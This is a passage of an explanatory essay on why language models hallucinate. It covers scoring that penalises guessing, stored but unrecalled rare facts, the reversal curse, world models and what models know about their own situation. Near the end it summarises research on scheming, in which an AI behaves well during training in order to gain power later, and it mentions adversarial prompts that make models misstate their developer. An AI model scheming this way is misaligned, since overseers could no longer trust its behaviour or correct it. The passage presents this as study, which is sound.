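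The habit still had some effect on the small models late in training. They were more accurate when the right answer was the more famous country. A test made up mostly of famous large countries would not reveal this.

### Declining to answer

The main reply is that a model doesn't have to guess. Kalai and colleagues stress that their bound makes errors unavoidable only for base models, which have been through pre-training alone. A program that answered from a database or a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text, since people rarely write that way. Post-training can make a language model behave more like this program.

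They argue that the usual tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for that answer and the tenth may give some. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who select models by such scores will tend to choose models that guess.

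They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. The blind guess at a birthday now has an expected score of about minus nine.

One widely used test already penalises mistakes. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their employer, the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports three figures for each model. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions that it doesn't answer correctly:

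hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and scales the result to lie between −100 and 100. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its accuracy is 60%, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, and its net score is 50.

When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the lowest hallucination rate was above 25%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination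 rate of 11%. By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led on accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The early November scores suggest that two leading models differ in how they handle questions they can't answer. Fable 5.1's net score was 46, so out of every 100 questions it must have got 68 right and 22 wrong. Carbon's figures imply about 59 right and only 5 wrong. Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but also more than four times as many false ones.

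Missing knowledge and false beliefs are therefore different failings, and reducing one needn't reduce the other. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. It can't have stored much specialist knowledge, but it rarely gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor on the test, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

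(As with the three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a wrong answer on this test may be a guess and not a false belief.)

These scores don't show how models handle singletons in particular. The questions are difficult and specialised, but Artificial Analysis doesn't sort them by how often the answers appear in training data, which is secret for most of these models. A model may miss a question because the fact never appeared in its training data, or because it failed to store or retrieve a fact that appeared many times.

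Declining also works only if the model has an internal signal that it lacks the answer. For an unknown birthday, an obvious candidate is the spread of probability over many dates. But a model that uses a shortcut, such as picking the more famous country, can put most of its probability on France when that is wrong, and a rule of answering only when confident won't catch the mistake.

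## Rare facts that are stored but not recalled

A model that gets a rare fact wrong may still have the fact in its parameters. The strongest evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. By their measure, the best models had encoded nearly all the facts, including the obscure ones, but often couldn't produce them when asked.

### One fact, ten questions

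The WikiProfile test has ten questions for each fact. One fact is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Two prompts test encoding. In one, the model has to continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. In the other, the same passage precedes a direct question about the bassist's name, because assistants are more used to answering questions than to continuing articles.

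Four questions test recall without the passage. Two ask, in different words, which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians from Friends Again. The other two run in reverse and ask which band Paterson formed with those musicians. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these and test *recognition*, the ability to pick the right answer from a list.

Each model answered every question eight times and passed if more than half of its answers were right, leaving out any that weren't clearly right or wrong. A fact counted as encoded after one pass, but as known only if the model passed all four recall questions. The team tested recall both with and without *thinking*, in which a model writes out intermediate text before it answers. They tested encoding only without thinking, so that models couldn't work out an answer they hadn't stored.

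| Model | Not encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.7% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 23.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 85.7% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two of the leading models of late 2025, had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts respectively. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11% and 12%.

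Calderon and colleagues' results for the Gemma models suggest that greater size improves both storage and recall, although the researchers conclude that it doesn't necessarily improve recall. The smallest model directly recalled only 6% of the facts it had encoded, while the largest recalled 47%. The largest model still had more unrecalled facts, because it had encoded so many more.

### Where rare facts go missing

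The team compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth to see whether rarity affects storage or recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

Multiplying these rates shows that the model could directly recall about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, but still recalled the encoded ones at the same rate, the 60% would have risen to 63%. The difference in encoding therefore explains only about 3 of the 24 percentage points between the two groups.

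Recall was the larger problem in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which fits the evidence that small models lack the capacity to store rare facts.

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the number of times a fact is mentioned, which could therefore partly reflect better recall. Better recall is a weaker explanation for the storage thresholds that Gu and colleagues found, because their models failed even at completing sentences, which is close to a test of whether a fact is stored.

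### Recall depends on the form of the training text

Rare facts may be harder to recall because they appear in fewer forms. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models on only one version of each biography. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, these models had encoded the facts but didn't know them.

More varied biographies solved the problem, and so did adding questions and answers to pre-training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in questions and answers about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though it had seen only one version of each of those people's biographies. Adding the questions after pre-training had worked far less well.

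In WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues made 104 comparisons between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and more conversational versions, and found no significant differences. The direction of a question mattered much more than its wording.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented celebrities, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, either all with the name first or all with the description first. For facts with the description first, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked questions such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked questions such as who Uriah Hawthorne was. For facts with the name first, the model was given the description and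 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

The models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so they didn't lack the logic. A similar pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. It knew that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name her son. (This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.)

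Next-token prediction helps to explain the failure. When a sentence gives the title before the composer, a model lowers its loss by predicting the composer from the title, but not by predicting the title from the composer.

A common fact will probably appear in the training data in both orders ("A is B" and "B is A"), but a rare one may not. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because of Zipf's law. They propose training on text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases in their original word order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models trained on facts in both orders were almost equally accurate in each direction.

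Calderon and colleagues interpret the reversal curse as a failure of recall, in which models have learned an association in both directions but can't always produce the answer. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74%. In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them.

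However, multiple choice may not show that much. A model can find Paterson's band in a list by recalling each band's bassist, which requires the fact only in its original direction. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models do something like this. The researchers trained chat models on facts about invented celebrities and gave them questions with four options. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned facts with the name before the description, it chose the right name for a description 78% of the time, although it almost never produced that name without options. For facts with the description before the name, it could produce the right name 86% of the time but chose correctly from a list only 31% of the time, close to chance. When asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing, models usually wrote one that began with a name.

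Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, give another reason to doubt that models use one stored fact to answer questions in both directions. They trained models to fill in hidden parts of sentences. The models could answer reverse questions if training sometimes hid the name that came first in a fact, so that they had to predict it from the rest. On the invented celebrities, one model reached 86% and another 45%, but both scored zero when training never hid that name.

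They then compared the models' internal activity for each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier detected no distinctive relationship between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored each direction separately, though the classifier could have missed a more complicated link. If ordinary language models work the same way, a model that fails a reverse question may not have stored the reversed fact after all.

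This could affect a large part of Calderon and colleagues' result. In the larger models they tested, 40 to 50% of the facts that counted as unknown without thinking did so only because the model failed the reverse questions. But this can't explain the whole result, since GPT-5 also failed at least one direct question on 17% of the facts it had encoded.

Predicting text from left to right also doesn't make the curse unavoidable. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing its training data (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*).

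### How thinking helps

Thinking can help a model recall a fact that it can't produce immediately. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but didn't directly know. It recovered only 5 to 15% of the facts they hadn't encoded, according to the researchers' summary, though their paper also gives the upper figure as 20%. The difference should have been smaller if thinking mainly helped models deduce answers from other knowledge.

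Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points when the facts were rare and by 11 when they were popular. It also cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why this works. One is the extra computation itself. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On one set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% the model reached with its own thinking. Using the sentence once helped less, and repeating it for more than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

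The other reason thinking helps is that related facts can lead a model to the answer. Without thinking, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The model could also answer correctly with thinking switched off when it was given the related facts from that list, without the one that identified the tenth king, but meaningless text of the same length didn't help.

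A model can also make up the intermediate facts it uses to reach an answer. On the same set of questions, 41% of attempts led to the right answer when all the intermediate facts were correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the answers, but a difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

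Telling a model to reason may not be enough. When Calderon and colleagues prompted the larger Gemma models to reason step by step, the models were more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts but less likely to give it consistently. Models specially trained to reason improved on both measures. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that, by default, even reasoning models don't search their stored knowledge as well as they could, and that further reinforcement learning can improve this.

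The leading models could recall 10 to 20% of the facts only by thinking, so a model that declined to answer whenever direct recall failed would miss facts it could have retrieved. Thinking takes time and money, however, so using it for every question would be wasteful.

### What the Wikipedia test can establish

Part of the reported gap between encoding and knowledge arises because knowledge is scored more strictly. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, whether it tested encoding or recall, and the results were independent. It would pass at least one of two encoding questions 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. Real results aren't independent, and the comparison between rare and popular facts applies the same rules to both groups.

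A model might also pass an encoding question by guessing from the passage, which averages 116 words. The team tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. The smallest Gemma model passed for only 14% of the facts, so most answers weren't obvious from the passages. The leading models still passed for nearly all the facts when the team required more than 99% of a model's answers to be right, so lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation. But a stronger model could make the same educated guess every time. Passages about events after a model's training ended would be a better check, because the model could only complete them correctly by guessing.

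The "rare" facts may not be very rare, because page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data. Developers use Wikipedia heavily and other websites copy it, so a model may have trained on a rarely viewed article many times. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly so that even small models would have encoded some of the facts. They expect a more direct measure of rarity to strengthen the trends they found, which could mean a wider gap between rare and popular facts in encoding as well as in recall.

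They also warn that their results may not apply outside Wikipedia, where Li's results from questions about little-known researchers are less encouraging. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Li's test measures only recall, so the model may have stored some of the facts it failed to recall.

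Li had seen the same ambiguity when asking successive models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed 19 challenges from the 2023 contest. GPT-4o may never have stored the names, or may have stored them but failed to recall them. To test this, a researcher would need to prompt it with a passage that closely resembled its training text, cut off just before one of the names. Such a passage is easy to find for a Wikipedia fact but much harder for a fact from an obscure web page, because developers rarely disclose which pages they used.

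## Situations that the training data never contains

A situation that never appears in the training data can't affect the loss, so minimising the loss doesn't favour a network that would handle it well over one that would handle it badly.

Suppose a network has to predict a number *y* from a number *x*. The training data contains only whole numbers, and *y* always equals *x*. Both of these functions fit the data perfectly:

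f(x) = x

g(x) = x + sin(πx)

The sine term is zero at every whole number, so the two functions have the same loss. But at 2.5, f gives 2.5 and g gives 3.5. Their losses would still be equal if the data included a billion more whole numbers.

Most people would choose f because it is simpler, but that preference doesn't come from the data. A trained network's answer at 2.5 also depends on its architecture (the way its parts connect), the optimiser, and features it has learned from other data. Researchers call the tendency to fill gaps one way rather than another an *inductive bias*. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains why every learner needs one. According to David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996, roughly, no learning method beats any other on unseen inputs if we average over every function that could have produced the data. A method therefore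 succeeds in practice only if its bias suits the world it is used in.

### A game with a "win" button

*Reinforcement learning* strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward, which leaves the same kind of freedom. The essayist Gwern Branwen illustrates this with a version of Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. In this version, a player can press a button marked "win" on the first move. A system that earns the maximum reward will press the button every time. It needs no knowledge of the rest of the game, however rich, and could forget any it had without earning less reward.

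Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that this describes the end of a process that real systems don't complete. Developers stop training language models long before the models stop improving, because further training would be a poor use of computing power. Turner thinks it is more useful to ask which internal mechanisms training tends to build from a given starting network. Two networks can play identically even if one uses a model of the board and the other uses rules of thumb.

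Gwern accepts that most systems outside simple games will stop short of that limit and keep traces of what they knew before. He expects a large language model controlling a robot to keep most of the knowledge it doesn't need to earn rewards, because it has capacity to spare. A smaller model trained to copy the robot's behaviour with less compute would probably lose much more. This fits the evidence on overwriting, which was worst in small networks. But the large model's extra knowledge would come from pre-training, where it lowered the loss, and the robot's rewards would not correct any errors in it.

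### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can predict well in ordinary situations without having learned much about what produces them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game like Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

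Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained networks of the kind used for language on sequences that gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One model trained on the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, another on slightly varied versions of these routes, and a third on random walks through the streets.

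All three models chose a legal turn almost 100% of the time on new journeys, and the model trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of them. But the models did less well on a test of whether they treated the same onward routes as possible after two different routes to the same intersection, when the destination was also the same. Out of a maximum of 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on varied routes scored 0.05, and the random-walk model scored 0.50. When the team drew a map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

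They then introduced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination in time. With no detours, the shortest-route model produced a valid journey 99% of the time. This fell to 66% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, and to 6% when the chance was 10%. The random-walk model still produced a valid journey 51% of the time when the chance was 75%.

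Much of this difference comes from the training data. A collection of shortest routes never shows a car that has just taken a bad turn, whereas random walks often do. The team found a similar contrast in Othello. A model trained on random legal games played almost perfectly when the team forced unusual moves on it, but a model trained on championship games failed immediately.

### A good map and a lost driver

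An incoherent set of routes doesn't prove that the map inside a model is incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and found distinct patterns that identified 99.6% of intersections, each with at least 90% accuracy. The model also used these patterns. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at a neighbouring intersection, the model produced the turn that led from there to the destination in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with none without the edit.

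They concluded that the model had an accurate map but sometimes misidentified the taxi's location on it. The patterns for different intersections overlap, as in superposition, so when the signal for the right intersection is weak, a wrong one can be more active. The signal became especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in the training data but 5.4% of those in one of the tests. Detours put a taxi in this kind of situation because the turn that a model gives the lowest probability usually leads away from the destination.

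When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This is good evidence that losing track of the taxi's position caused part of the problem, although 28% of the detour journeys still failed.

The reply does not hold for the models trained on shortest or slightly varied routes. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the first and 17% in the second. (Vafa and colleagues had read the taxi's position correctly about 91% of the time, but they averaged over journeys, which probably gives busy intersections more weight.) These models represented the direction of the destination but little of the map.

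The random-walk model also gave similar patterns to intersections where the same turns were legal, so mistaking one for another often caused no error at the next move. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello models. They trained the models further to reproduce the whole board, and even when the result was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The models had recovered enough of the board to predict what came next, which is all their original training had tested.

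Developers can change the training objective without changing the data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models trained on the shortest routes through Manhattan handled occasional detours better when training required them to predict several turns ahead.

### Two theories of the same orbits

Two models can also make good predictions on the same data by different means, as the history of astronomy shows. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to other problems:

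F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a model with 109 million parameters to continue them. Its predictions for unfamiliar solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

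They then trained the model further on a sample of the true forces, had it predict others, and used software to search for a simple formula that matched its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), so distance had no effect. When the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, its predictions led to the correct law every time.

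The original training task didn't require the model to calculate forces, because ellipses were enough to predict the orbits. A planet's mass, for instance, hardly affects its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the model two of the true forces for each test orbit, so that it only had to work out the effect of distance, but it still failed.

They also ran a small test on three leading language models of mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet with ten of the forces filled in, and most of the predictions were poor. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise a law that they could have stated if asked. Current models are also much stronger than these three.

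In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the original failure to how the data represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The model therefore started with no information about which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks plain coordinates and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

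Their networks now predicted orbits well, but the theory they learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a network's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well; with two, the reverse was true. The training data and the loss formula were the same, so this one feature of the architecture determined whether the network's theory was closer to Kepler's or Newton's.

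The network with the longer memory also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two points. A developer who chose by prediction error would therefore pick the network that fits ellipses. The difference might matter if a passing star pulled a planet off its ellipse, since a network that calculates forces would at least have a useful starting point. Liu and colleagues expect such a network to generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Their method also shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it.

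### What broad competence guarantees

These experiments show that a model can do one task well without learning what underlies it. Two theorems show that a model can't do well across a wide enough range of tasks without learning what underlies them.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a system that must make good decisions after its surroundings change. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where every patient has received a drug that cures some diseases but has side effects. The doctor knows about the drug but can't experiment on the patients. Richens and Everitt prove that a system which makes nearly the best possible decisions after every change in a large set must have learned an approximate causal model, a model of what affects what and how strongly. The closer its decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model must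 be.

Predicting data from unchanged conditions doesn't require knowing which way causation runs. If a disease and a symptom tend to occur together, the statistics can be the same whichever causes the other, and a predictor can use the correlation in either case. The direction matters when somebody treats the symptom, because if the disease is the cause, it will still be there.

The other theorem concerns goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show that anyone who can observe how a system pursues enough different goals can work out a model of its environment from its choices. Suppose that a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If it is good at its job, its choice reveals which course is more likely to succeed. By posing many such choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action will lead from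 one state to another. The error in this estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the system can handle, and δ is its highest failure rate relative to the best possible system. A system that achieves goals of up to 101 steps at least 90% as often as the best possible system has n = 101 and δ = 0.1. If P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.075, so the system's behaviour must reflect a fairly accurate model.

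But if P is 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. Under the theorem, this very competent system could still treat the event as impossible, or as more than five times as likely as it is. Richens and colleagues note that imperfect systems may not have to learn about rare events. They also prove that a system pursuing only immediate results need not have learned any world model, even if it achieves those results as well as possible.

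Both theorems assume that a system is competent and prove that it must have a model of its world. They don't show that training will produce that competence, and Richens and Everitt point out that no system can learn a causal model that its training data leaves undetermined. The 2024 theorem also assumes that the system's decisions don't affect its surroundings, and the 2025 theorem assumes that the system can see everything relevant, that the rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other.

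The guarantee therefore covers only the tasks the system has mastered. In Gwern's game, a player can win by pressing one button, so winning doesn't require any knowledge of Othello. A player who could also win without the button, lose on purpose or capture any chosen corner would need to know how the game works. The taxi model trained on shortest routes had mastered ordinary journeys but not detours, so neither theorem implies that it had a map.

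But the tasks needn't be very elaborate. The proof of the 2025 theorem uses only a small set of simple either-or goals, yet the resulting model contains enough information to plan for many others. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered an accurate model even from systems that failed completely at some goals. So training on a moderate variety of tasks could give a system knowledge that is useful well beyond those tasks.

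### A fact that stays in one language

A fact can be common in one part of the training data and absent from another. People who speak both Arabic and English can usually repeat in English what they read in Arabic. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested whether language models can do the same. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixed documents about them into bilingual training data, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language.

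A score of 50% on their measure means that each mention of a fact in a model's other language improves its answers half as much as a mention in the language of the question. A model with 360 million parameters, trained on equal amounts of English and Arabic, scored 0.9%. At that rate, it takes more than 100 mentions in the other language to equal one in the language of the question. A similar model for English and Russian scored 1.9%, and an English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9%.

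English and Arabic differ in grammar, script and much else. To isolate the cause, Gaber and colleagues created two copies of English that differed only in their token ID numbers, so "bicycle" in one copy had nothing visibly in common with "bicycle" in the other. The score was −2.6%, effectively zero, and increasing the model's size to 7 billion parameters didn't help. The model had learned nearly the same structure twice. A simple transformation could align much of one copy's internal word codes with the other's, but training had not connected the matching words.

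The loss partly explains why. If a fact appears only in the first copy of English, predicting text in the second copy never requires it, so not knowing it there doesn't increase the loss.

Connecting the words raised the score sharply, to 83% when each pair of matching tokens shared half of its code and to 79% when matching tokens only started training with identical codes. The second score was lower because further training made some of those codes diverge. For real languages, the team replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the small model's score from 0.9% to 12.6%, and the same method raised the Russian score to 23.3%. Shuffling the Arabic dictionary, so that words shared tokens but not meanings, cut the Arabic score to 3.0%.

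Most of the barrier between real languages therefore remained after this change. The models were also small by current standards and had no post-training. Real web data contains dictionaries and translated pages, which might help to link languages. However, replacing some words with translations during training raised the English–Arabic score to only 2.2%.

The problem barely showed in the models' average performance. The small model predicted English slightly better after training on both languages than after training on the English half alone, even though almost no facts had transferred between the languages.

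### How far rules can carry

Networks can also do well in situations that their training data hardly covers. The random-walk taxi model was trained on journeys that typically began nine moves from the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues gave it journeys between places typically 32 moves apart, it reached the destination in 81% of them. In some of the failures, the model ran out of moves because it wandered like the random walks it had learned from.

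Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which researchers edited an Othello model's internal record of the board, sometimes to a position that never appeared in its training data. The model's predictions changed to match the new position, so what it had learned about legal moves also worked on unfamiliar boards, at least in a game with a few fixed rules.

A network can apply a rule where it has no data, because examples elsewhere help to determine the rule. The larger OLMo models learned from half of the invented comparisons between tokens and could then answer the other half. As the orbits and taxi routes show, whether a network finds the right rule depends on its inductive bias and on how varied its examples are. Developers can improve both.

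No architecture or optimiser can work out an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so the singleton bounds apply to any design. Similarly, the taxi model couldn't deduce the street plan of Boston, however good its map of Manhattan. The fact about the invented company's bicycles is arbitrary too, but the models had seen it in Arabic and lacked the connection to English, which translation could have provided.

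## What a model can learn about its own situation

A model's training data can't describe how the finished model behaves or give the date when someone uses it, because the text existed before the model did.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, separates general information about the world from *self-locating* information, which is about which thing in the world a system is, and where and when it is. A street map gives general information, while the reader's position on it is self-locating. A model could know a lot about how companies train language models without applying any of it to itself.

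Carlsmith asks whether advanced AI systems might behave well during training as a way to gain power later. A system could follow this strategy only if it had *situational awareness*, which he defines as understanding that it is a model in training, what the training will reward, and roughly how the world works. He thinks it very plausible that capable models will learn general information about the world. He also tends to expect at least some of them to learn self-locating information, meaning facts about their own place in that world, but he is less confident of this.

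He expects this because some jobs require it. A robot butler has to know where its body is so it doesn't knock over the plants, what time it is so it can schedule appointments, and what its abilities are so it can judge which tasks to accept. A software assistant that answers email and browses the web needs much of the same information, and it may also learn about the company that built it from the web. If developers train a model on work like this, mistakes about its own situation lower its score, so training tends to reduce them.

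Carlsmith suggests that other jobs, such as coding and perhaps some research on AI safety, may not require it. He also doubts that predicting text gives a model much reason to have a concept of itself. A model that says it is GPT-4 may only have learned that this is the usual reply to a certain kind of question. But he is wary of relying on that explanation. If a model uses the claim as coherently as something that understood it would, he thinks we should assume by default that the model does understand it.

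### Text about other models

Web text contains a lot about language models, but nearly all of it concerns earlier ones. Even a true statement about the model in training would be of limited use, because a sentence doesn't identify its reader. Carlsmith makes this point in a footnote, with an invented message telling whichever model is predicting it that it is in training at OpenAI, on a particular server. Models from many companies may train on that footnote. They can all lower their loss by learning what such messages look like, and none of them has to work out whether the message is true of itself. (Carlsmith adds that the reader might be at Google.)

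Models therefore have to learn about themselves in other ways, most directly through post-training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced the origin of models' statements about themselves in two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2, using models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The stock sentences in which assistants deny being conscious were almost absent from the pre-training text but common in the sample dialogues used for post-training. Those dialogues contain only around 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pre-training. A self-description that is too rare to matter in pre-training can therefore be one of the most frequent things a model has to predict in post-training.

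These small models didn't consistently apply what post-training had taught them about themselves. Developers mark the turns in a conversation with special tokens. When Šekrst left these out, the models mostly went back to describing themselves as they had before post-training. When asked to write its own diary, one post-trained model described a typical human day. When asked to write as a fictional AI, it wrote 12 of 25 entries in the style of an AI, so it had general information about how such a diary might read but didn't apply it to itself. Šekrst warns that these results may not hold for leading assistants, which go through far more post-training.

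A model can also infer things about itself from what it knows about similar systems. If it has learned that it is an AI assistant and has read how companies build assistants, it can infer that it probably went through the same stages. This works for traits that most assistants share. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking Claude 3 Sonnet about itself activated internal features connected with robots, consciousness and entrapment. This suggests that the model used what it had learned about AI in general to fill gaps in its understanding of itself.

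The same inference fails for details that differ between systems. *STEMMA* (2026) describes tests of whether models would misstate their developer when given adversarial prompts. The models that did mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies are among the most prominent in the field, so the models may have defaulted to famous names, as a small model does when it answers that France is larger than Brazil. Another possible cause is that developers often train new models on text from those companies' assistants.

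The last route is to give the model facts about its situation when it is used. Developers usually place a block of text called a *system prompt* before the user's first message, and it can include the model's name, its tools and today's date. Only this route can supply facts that change after training. It works only if the model uses the information consistently, and research on how models handle the date shows that they may not.

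### Two versions of the current year

A model can reveal what year it takes the present to be without anybody asking. After "In 1960 there", an English sentence will probably continue with "was" or "were", and after "In 2045 there", probably with "will". van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used this to define what they call the *associative current year*, or the implied year for short. They gave models the phrase with every year in a range and found the first year for which

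P(was or were) < P(is, are or will)

They compared the result with the *declarative current year*, the average answer to ten prompts that ask directly for the year.

Researchers tested how well the implied year matches the end of the training data for 13 models that had only been pre-trained.

| Models | End of training data | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B, GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 |
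| Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 |
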